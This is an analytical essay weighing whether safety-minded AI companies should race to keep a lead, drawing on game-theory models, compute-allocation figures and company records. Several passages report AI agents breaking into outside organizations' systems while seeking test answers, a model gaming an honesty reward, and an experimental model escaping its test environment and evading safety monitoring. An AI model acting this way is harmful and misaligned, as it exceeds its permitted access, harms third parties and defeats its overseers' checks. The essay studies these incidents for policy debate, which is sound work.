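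The agents soon restored their message board. Some of them, stuck on a very hard test, began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data, and they later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, out of 898 in the test. The break-in didn't raise their scores. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

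The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest of the six dated from April. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. One older model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

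Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that by spring it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them.

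Google's models had done something similar. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, the outside firm that had also run Anthropic's tests. Meta's models had been involved in a similar breach. Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

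Models from all three companies with the best safety grades broke into other organizations' systems, and none of the companies caught it in time. The grades don't reflect this, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before any of the incidents became public.

The leaders have the most capable models and run a great many tests, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident, so these incidents don't show that they are less careful than their followers. A developer that ran no such tests would have had no incidents to disclose. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept the records and went back to read them.

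The incidents also matter to the reply because they show that a company can employ many safety researchers, publish long risk reports, and still miss for weeks what its own models are doing. The reply depends on comparing a careful developer with a careless one, and this evidence raises the estimated risk from the careful one. The incidents also give more reason to worry about followers catching up, since OpenAI expects open models to gain similar abilities, and many of the people who run them will have no security team watching.

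### Whether caution lasts

A company's caution can change with its position. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Companies have therefore used this argument as a reason to become less cautious, which weakens its premise that keeping them in front matters.

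The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but thought the company was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both could be right if a company trying its best under this much pressure still takes large risks.

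Some followers have become more careful as their models have improved. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 after finding that the model was better at hacking than the company had expected. In October, Concordia reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot was restricting the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

A follower that took the lead would probably feel more of this pressure. Its models would be the first to have each new dangerous ability, and governments would watch it more closely. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. The new leader would also have more customers and more money to lose in a disaster.

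However, a company that had just taken the lead would need time to act on good intentions. It would have to hire safety researchers, build monitoring tools and learn how to test its models while trying to stay ahead. The overall grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell between December 2025 and July 2026 as their models grew more capable. It is reasonable to expect a new leader to become more careful than it is today, but not to assume that it would quickly match Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

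### When the winner's care matters

In Grace's summary of the original objection, who wins could matter because the winner's competence determines whether the world survives and its values shape what happens afterward.

In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace argues that AI may not be a normal arms race. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could be the losing move. She compares the race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. But one person reasons that, although running might break the ice, Bob might run anyway, and he can run more carefully than Bob.

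The runner may be right about Bob, but he is wrong to compare himself with Bob without asking whether the ice will hold either of them. Grace also points out that what is good for the runner may not be good for the crowd. Researchers and investors might care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, but most people have little reason to.

Whether this answers the reply depends on how hard it is to control very capable AI. The following figures are invented, and give the chance of catastrophe when the first developer reaches a dangerous level. The last column assumes the leader slows down and a less careful follower reaches that level a year later than the leader would have, with the benefit of another year of safety research.

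| How hard control turns out to be | Careful leader now | Less careful follower now | Less careful follower a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Hard, but possible with enough care | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Beyond anyone's current ability | 90% | 97% | 80% |

If both developers could arrive today, the choice between them would change the risk by 40 percentage points in the middle row and by no more than 7 in the others. With the extra year included, slowing down still raises the risk in the middle row, from 20 percent to 45, but lowers it in the bottom row, from 90 percent to 80, even though the follower is the more dangerous developer.

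Someone who finds all three rows equally likely should want the leader to keep going, since slowing adds about five points to the average risk. If the first two rows remain as likely as each other, slowing is better once the chance of the bottom row exceeds 57 percent. People can therefore agree about how careless the followers are and still disagree about slowing down.

Some evidence supports the bottom row. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. If the company with the highest safety grade has no plan, its extra care might make little difference with superintelligence. But he said only that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was more than 10 percent, which is compatible with thinking that care matters a lot.

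The best evidence for the middle row comes from an experiment Anthropic ran after its incidents. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments where it could get high scores by cheating, then put it through simulated situations, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model without this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved much less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

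Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models and has an interest in showing that its precautions work. Still, comparing the same model with and without the flawed training is a good way to test the effect of those precautions. The experiment suggests that a developer that checks its training environments carefully will get a safer model than one that doesn't, at least at today's level of capability. A follower could close some of this gap by copying the leader's checks.

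The middle row may describe the next generation or two of models, and the bottom row the systems that come after them. If so, it matters that a careful company leads for now, but its lead will become less useful as models grow more powerful, unless somebody learns how to control them.

### The fear of authoritarian power

The other half of the argument concerns values, and Amodei worries about both. In a passage that Bauschard quotes from the September essay, he writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing." He adds that even if they avoided those risks, these projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

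The phrase "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, published twelve days earlier, of its failures in security and alignment. But the claim about military domination doesn't depend on that phrase, because China might build very safe AI and use it to coerce other countries.

The Chinese government can't use an AI to dominate anyone if the developer has lost control of it. Helping Chinese companies with safety research would therefore make such an accident less likely, but could make domination more likely. People who mainly fear an accident should welcome giving that help, while people who mainly fear the Chinese government might refuse to give it.

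The argument about values also applies to fewer followers. Meta, xAI and Mistral all have poor safety grades, but nobody expects them to bring about Chinese government control of the world. The argument therefore gives no reason to object if one American company slows down and another takes its place. It becomes relevant when the whole American industry slows down by more than its lead over China, which is also the limit Amodei sets.

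Bauschard finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI in general could escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI would stay under the state's control. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei says only that China could dominate *if* it avoided the alignment risks. But anyone who thinks those risks are large should discount the danger of Chinese domination accordingly. If there is a 60 percent chance that a Chinese project would lose control of its AI, the chance of deliberate domination is at most 40 percent, and lower if having the best AI doesn't guarantee domination.

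A Chinese lead in a specific capability could still be dangerous. Bauschard gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. He would regard that as a serious strategic advantage, unlike a slightly higher place on a general ranking. An authoritarian government would also face fewer domestic limits on using such an advantage, although governments that repress their own people don't always attack others.

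Bauschard's last objection is that trying to prevent Chinese domination could start the conflict that Amodei wants to avoid. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that US companies were close to human-level AI. Beijing could see a large American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act, and the danger would be greatest when that lead was growing fastest. This is speculation about how Chinese leaders would react, though much of the case for racing is speculative too.

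## What a lead can do for safety

The reply's fourth premise is that cautious leaders use their lead to lower the risk. This requires some precaution that a company can take when it is ahead but not when it is tied with its rivals. The five main candidates differ in how much they slow the leader down.

- Testing a model for longer before the next step. The next step has to wait for the results, so this slows the leader directly.
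- Research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. This takes researchers and compute away from capability work, and it delays the next model if the company has to finish the research first.
- Stronger security against theft. A company can buy much of this, although researchers work less freely when fewer of them can reach the weights.
- Holding back a finished model. This doesn't slow the leader's real progress if it keeps training.
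- Setting norms that rivals or governments later adopt. A company can publish its practices at any speed, but it will struggle to persuade others to test for longer if it doesn't do so itself.

Security matters for every other use of a lead, because theft can wipe out the lead at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted in early 2026 that either the US or China could get a meaningful lead without much better security.

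### Spending a lead means slowing down

Longer testing and alignment research most directly address the danger of losing control, and both take time. If a developer with an eight-month lead spends five months on them, it reaches the next level of capability five months later than it could have, and its lead shrinks to three months. People who want the leading developers to slow down are asking for the same kind of delay, though usually a longer one.

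This is a problem for anyone who uses the reply against every slowdown. If a leader should never use any of its lead to slow down, a large lead is no safer than a small one, and premise 4 is false. If it should use some, slowing down by that much is good by the reply's own standard. Its proponents can still argue that a leader should slow by less than its lead, keep a margin for error, and choose the right time to do it.

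Someone might want a careful developer to lead for another reason, such as keeping an authoritarian government from dominating others. A lead could serve that purpose even if the developer never used it to make its AI safer. But that argument is about who holds power, and is no reason to think the leader's AI will be safer.

In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Amodei proposed using export controls to create a "security buffer," a lead of one or two years over China. He suggested using part of that lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Without export controls, he expected the two countries to reach that point at the same time, and he thought competitive pressure would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

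By his own dates, the two-year buffer would have been long enough only if interpretability matured faster than he was prepared to bet, or powerful AI came later than he feared. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years of the essay, and the early end of that range was 2030. But he thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and adding two years to the later date gives only 2029.

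The buffer would also belong to the whole country, so a company with two American rivals a few weeks behind it could not use that lead to slow down alone. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, where he doubted that any slowdown was possible even among companies in democracies and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed a common legal framework to manage the race between those companies. He thought the buffer would last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. By June 2026, he was writing that export controls, transparency laws and better data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough."

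### Safety work at full speed

A supporter of the reply may answer that a leader doesn't have to slow down, because one team can work on safety while another builds the next model. This is partly right. In his post on the employees' statement, Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI companies massively underinvest in safety and would benefit, on purely selfish grounds, from shifting resources into it. Until the attack on Hugging Face, he favored that shift and opposed forcing a slowdown for its own sake.

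A lead matters for safety work that slows a company down. Safety work that benefits the company enough to justify the effort is not a reason to want a lead, because followers have the same selfish reason to do it, and a company tied with its rivals can do it too.

Working in parallel also has limits. Suppose the next model takes four months to build, and the safety work that should come before it takes six. Starting both at once cuts the wait from six months to two. If the safety work took three months, there would be no wait. So a leader can be careful without slowing down only as long as safety work keeps up with capability work.

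Safety work doesn't seem to be keeping up at the leading companies. Anthropic has admitted that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence. Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders were talking openly at the time about the arrival of human-level AI. Some safety work also can't start early, because a company can't test a model's behavior before the model exists, and what it learns from one model may change how it should build the next.

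A better version of the answer is that AI will soon do most of the safety research, so building stronger models sooner also makes them safe sooner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are scarce and slow. He points out that time still matters even if AI does nearly all the work. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the four months in the example become 12 days and the six months become 18, so the safety work still finishes last. To change that, the company has to give safety a larger share of its AI labor, which leaves less for building the next model.

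### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

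Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by accepting a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gives up as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

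With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead results in a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If no one has a lead, nobody takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

This is the clearest support for premise 4. The safety benefit comes entirely from the leader giving up speed, since a leader that gave up none would cause a disaster however far ahead it was. The leader gives up its whole lead for safety at full enmity, and it can give up more than its lead at lower enmity because the second team would rather see a safe rival win than win dangerously itself. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

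The table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have and calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 1. At that value, dropping every precaution is just enough for a team to make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
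| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, meaning that skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

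The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Every team then chooses the same level of safety, so a team that happens to be ahead is no more careful than the rest. A clear lead makes a team more careful only if the team knows about it, but teams that learn they are close to their rivals cut their precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find the same two effects in a later model (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). In it, a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is so decisive that a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory. In the model by Armstrong and his coauthors, the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible.

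The model's result depends on three other assumptions. First, safety always reduces speed, so the model excludes precautions that save as much time as they take. Second, every team understands the danger and wants to avoid it. A leader that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to use its lead for safety. Third, capability comes by chance, so no team can improve its position by racing or by copying the leader. The model therefore shows what a lead is worth to a team that already has one, but leaves out what a team must give up to get one, which is the subject of the ratchet objection.

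### When a closer rival is safer

A bigger lead is never worse in that model, but it sometimes is in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). There, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, moving up through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows more, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work, which gives states a reason to wait.

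Whether a lead makes things safer depends mostly on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too crude to have much chance of winning, the laggard holds off deploying it. A clear lead is then safer than a close race, because a laggard that caught up would start deploying. But if enmity is high and the crude technology has a fair chance of winning, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands.

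In a wide range of cases, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the crude technology. Effectiveness here is roughly the chance that the crude technology decides the race each time a state deploys it. If the product is no more than twice the risk of the well-understood version, both states wait until the technology is safe. Above that threshold, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, but this reverses once the product passes a second, higher threshold.

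A modest lead over a capable and hostile rival may therefore be worse than no lead. The reply works only if the lead is so large that the rival gives up, or if relations are good enough that the rival is willing to wait. Export controls affect both the rival's capability and its hostility. They make China's technology less effective, but China's commerce ministry has already cited Amodei's support for them as evidence of American hostility. In this model, the controls reduce the danger only if they lower the rival's capability by a larger proportion than they increase its hostility.

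The result depends on the model's assumption that the laggard's chance of winning from behind doesn't shrink as the leader pulls away. That is plausible for a new weapon but less so for superintelligence, which a developer far behind the frontier may be unable to build. In that case, a lead is safer than the model implies. Stafford and colleagues also assume that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and that neither effort nor copying can change how fast knowledge grows. Where the model allows several outcomes, they study the least risky one, so their figures apply to rivals that coordinate on caution when they can.

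Their other main finding is that safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Above about 20 percent, both hold back, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would therefore lead both states to take a risk they had been avoiding. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway. Even so, a leader can do useful safety work at full speed and lose the benefit by deploying sooner.

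A leader can also use its lead to obtain restraint from a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the rewards of coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

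Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the fact that safety research takes time. There may be situations in which humanity survives only if developers slow down. He writes that someone who accepts this but rejects all restraint is saying "our plan is to die" in those situations.

He says a single company can either burn a lead, which means slowing down without falling behind, or drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away, but the companies still racing go on creating the danger. Burning a lead avoids that problem, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If every developer races to gain a lead to burn later, none may end up with much of a lead.

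Carlsmith also gives an example with two countries in which, as in Grace's first game, each side does best by matching the other. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing while the rival holds back therefore raises the chance by 40 percentage points.

In such a situation, assuming the other side will race can cause a race. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race no matter what the other does, in which case the example doesn't apply.

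Much of the essay is about how restraint could do harm, and Carlsmith worries most about concentrating power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or reject AI systems without owning any, as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them, but rival countries have no neutral body that both would trust with their technical secrets. An international slowdown could therefore end with a single shared project or with one country enforcing the rules on everyone else, and either would put enormous power in one place. A company that uses up its own lead by slowing down poses less of this danger, although a race to build up such a lead can concentrate power too.

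He also takes seriously the concern raised in the reply that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a political backlash that makes later safety measures harder.

He prefers restraint in the form of a check, at each new level of capability, on whether it is safe to continue. The standards could change if unapproved projects were catching up. This suits a leader with a limited lead better than one long pause, because the leader can spend a few weeks or months at each stage and reassess how close its rivals are.

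### How much time is enough

Delay also does harm. People go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure, at a rate Carlsmith puts at about 0.75 percent of the population a year. Humanity also remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he gives a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve in each of at least the first few years.

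He is less confident about decades, partly because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, so catching up would take longer.

Other judgments of how much time is needed range from months to a decade. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matches each plan to a level of political will. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent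 under Plan E, which assumes the least political will.

When Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, Greenblatt responded with an estimate for Anthropic. If the company led by three months, he thought the chance of an AI takeover would still be high, perhaps around 20 percent. With two or three years spent well on safety, he thought it would be substantially lower, but he didn't expect Anthropic to get that long. His estimate across all scenarios was about 40 percent. The difference between 40 and 20 percent can't be attributed to three months of extra work alone, because the lower estimate is also for a case where a company like Anthropic leads.

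*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, also recommends a ten-year delay. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Carlsmith attributes part of the spread in these numbers to differences in what people hope to do with the time. People who expect AI to do the alignment research can hope to finish in a few years, while those who want to make human researchers more intelligent first would probably need more than a decade.

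These figures are all personal judgments, and nobody has measured how fast risk falls with time. But most of them are longer than any existing lead. The US is four to nine months ahead of China, and the top American companies are nearly level with one another. A careful company acting alone is therefore in Plan C's position at best. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, that plan assumes both that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

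Greenblatt suggests that democracies could use a lead in compute to gain time for safety work, by putting only as much compute into capabilities as their adversaries do and the rest into safety. The US has about nine times as much compute as China, so eight-ninths of US compute would go to safety. But he warns that this may not add much calendar time once AI has automated AI research, because progress could then be very fast. If the compute advantage makes American research about three times as fast, giving it up would mean that two months of progress takes six. The US would have far more resources for safety in those extra four months than any company has had, but it would have no margin for error.

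*Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a strategy for Magma, an imaginary developer that wants to minimize these risks. Magma should scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI has made AI software research more than about three times as fast. Its safety staff should mostly prepare during that period by warning others of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. After that, Magma might seek a long coordinated pause, or let AI carry on the research if AI can do so safely.

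This is probably the most coherent form of the reply, because it includes a point at which the racing is supposed to end. Until then, though, Magma's progress also makes its followers more capable, and several companies following the same plan could reach that point together, leaving none of them with a lead. Magma would also have to recognize the point when it came. A company that fears its rivals can always find a reason to scale for one more month, so the plan is much more credible if the company announces beforehand what it will measure and what result will make it slow down.

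## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety work

Premise 4 is about how companies behave, so their records are evidence for or against it. A leader spends its lead when it gives up speed for safety while it is ahead. For example, it might move researchers and chips from capability work to safety work, or delay the next training run until it understands the last model. Safety work that doesn't slow the company down doesn't count, because the company could do it without a lead.

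Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that wants more compute for safety research and can take it from capability research or from paying customers. Taking chips from capability research delays each new capability, while taking them from customers reduces revenue but does not delay the company's next models.

Gan finds that AI companies can make development much safer by moving chips from serving customers to safety research. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips this way, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. The model includes a regulator that limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a long slowdown. Still, a company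 that sacrifices revenue may be doing a lot for safety without giving up any of its technical lead.

### Six percent of the research compute

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of the three measurements is how the company divides its compute. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development.

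In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic calculated the share of compute used for safety research. Anthropic left out work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company therefore calls the figure conservative. It adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor measure of effort.

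These points about effort are fair, but premise 4 depends on what the leader gives up. If safety research needs little compute, it takes little compute away from capability work.

A formula of Greenblatt's gives a rough idea of how much that is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to relate progress in AI software to the labor and compute that go into research:

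progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If Anthropic gave the 6 percent of compute used for safety research back to capability research, its capability research would progress slightly less than 3 percent faster. Using that compute for safety therefore slows the company by about ten days a year. Raising safety research's share to 25 percent would slow capability research by about a tenth.

Labor matters more in this formula. If a fifth of Anthropic's research labor also went to safety, the company would be 14 percent slower than if it put everything into capability, a loss of about seven weeks a year. The one-fifth figure is invented, and none of Anthropic's three measurements covers how it divides its staff.

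A single week can also be unrepresentative, for instance if a large training run is under way. This one fell between a security drive that most teams had finished by early summer and a partial halt to training in August. It probably reflects how Anthropic works when nothing has recently gone wrong.

Even a small share can be a lot of compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the quarter's spending went to research, which is only a guess, safety's 6 percent share cost about $300 million, more than two-thirds of the 2023 total.

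Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the problem. If making AI safe takes a fixed amount of work, growing budgets will eventually pay for it. But if each stronger model brings new problems, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and a constant share may leave it as far behind as before. Anthropic, for example, faced the second kind of problem when it had difficulty checking its training environments as fast as it produced them.

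Anthropic also says it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. If that includes the compute share, Anthropic would presumably devote more compute to safety if its competitors did the same. This is reasonable in a close race, but it means the 6 percent is what Anthropic thinks it can spare while racing. The figure doesn't yet allow a fair comparison with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would need a common method and independent checks.

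### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the share of compute it had promised.

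The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the July 2023 total would have been under 7 percent of the company's compute a year later and less than 1 percent by July 2026. Even keeping the promise in full would soon have used very little of OpenAI's lead.

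This is one of the better tests of premise 4 because OpenAI was ahead. It had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors needed roughly a year to match it. OpenAI had publicly called the problem urgent and said how much computing power it would commit to solving it. If the reports are right, it still gave priority to other uses for its chips.

### What the companies publish

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at the companies' publications for another sign of their priorities. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all published by the end of 2025. He had an AI model estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

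The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's may have risen slightly. Finke concludes that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023. He also offers a more innocent explanation for the fall, which is that people working on products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

Commenters found two larger problems. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment studies on a separate website, which Finke hadn't searched. The companies also publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety can make up a large share of a company's publications but a small share of its research. A rising share of safety publications might also only mean that a company has become more secretive about its other work. The study is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's compute figure, even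 though it covers more companies and more years.

### What slowed when Anthropic held back

Anthropic's record includes several delays. The table separates delays to releases from delays to capability work, because only delays to capability work reduce a technical lead.

| When | What Anthropic did | Effect on release | Effect on capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kept the first Claude for research | Delayed until March 2023 | No known slowdown |
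| February 2026 | Discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training | Very small | Lost three days |
| April 2026 | Gave Mythos Preview only to selected users | Restricted | Continued |
| April 2026 | Froze changes to its training environments | Unclear | Partly slowed for about a month |
| Spring 2026 | Moved engineers and researchers to security and related work | Most new product features paused | Partly slowed |
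| July 2026 | Kept a stronger model for internal use | No release planned | Continued with the model's help |
| August 2026 | Paused higher-risk training | Unclear | Partly slowed for several weeks |

The most famous delay was Anthropic's in 2022. Its *Core views on AI safety* explains that the company trained the first Claude that spring, used it for safety research, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up the chance to sell the first popular chatbot, partly because it feared starting a race, but OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. The delay lost Anthropic customers and fame, but its researchers could keep improving Claude in the meantime.

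By mid-July 2026, about three months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic had built Mythos 5 and two models that it had not released. Mowshowitz describes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's report for August. "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it only for internal use. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5.

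The model that Anthropic held back is also the one best suited to building its successors, so withholding it from release does not slow Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons not to release it. It may be too specialized to sell, or too dangerous, or Anthropic may worry that it would speed up other developers.

Companies can also keep models unreleased for reasons that have little to do with caution. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from research models that OpenAI had never planned to sell. A company's list of withheld models is therefore poor evidence for premise 4 unless the company explains why it withheld each one and what its researchers did with the model in the meantime.

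Anthropic's changes to its training program are better evidence, and the company has described them in some detail. In February, Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments that had taught it this behavior.

For about a month starting in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Staff rebuilt the system and checked every environment they had repaired before using it again. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use, including tasks no model could complete and tasks a model could pass by cheating.

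That spring, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and each team had to meet strict conditions before going back. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August.

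These steps fit premise 4 better than anything else in the record, because Anthropic gave up researchers' time and training time to take them. They also came when the company may have been well ahead with Mythos Preview. However, a purely commercial company might have done much of the same. Anthropic froze the environments because they were defective, and fixing broken tasks makes models more capable as well as safer. The security work also protects the company's most valuable secrets.

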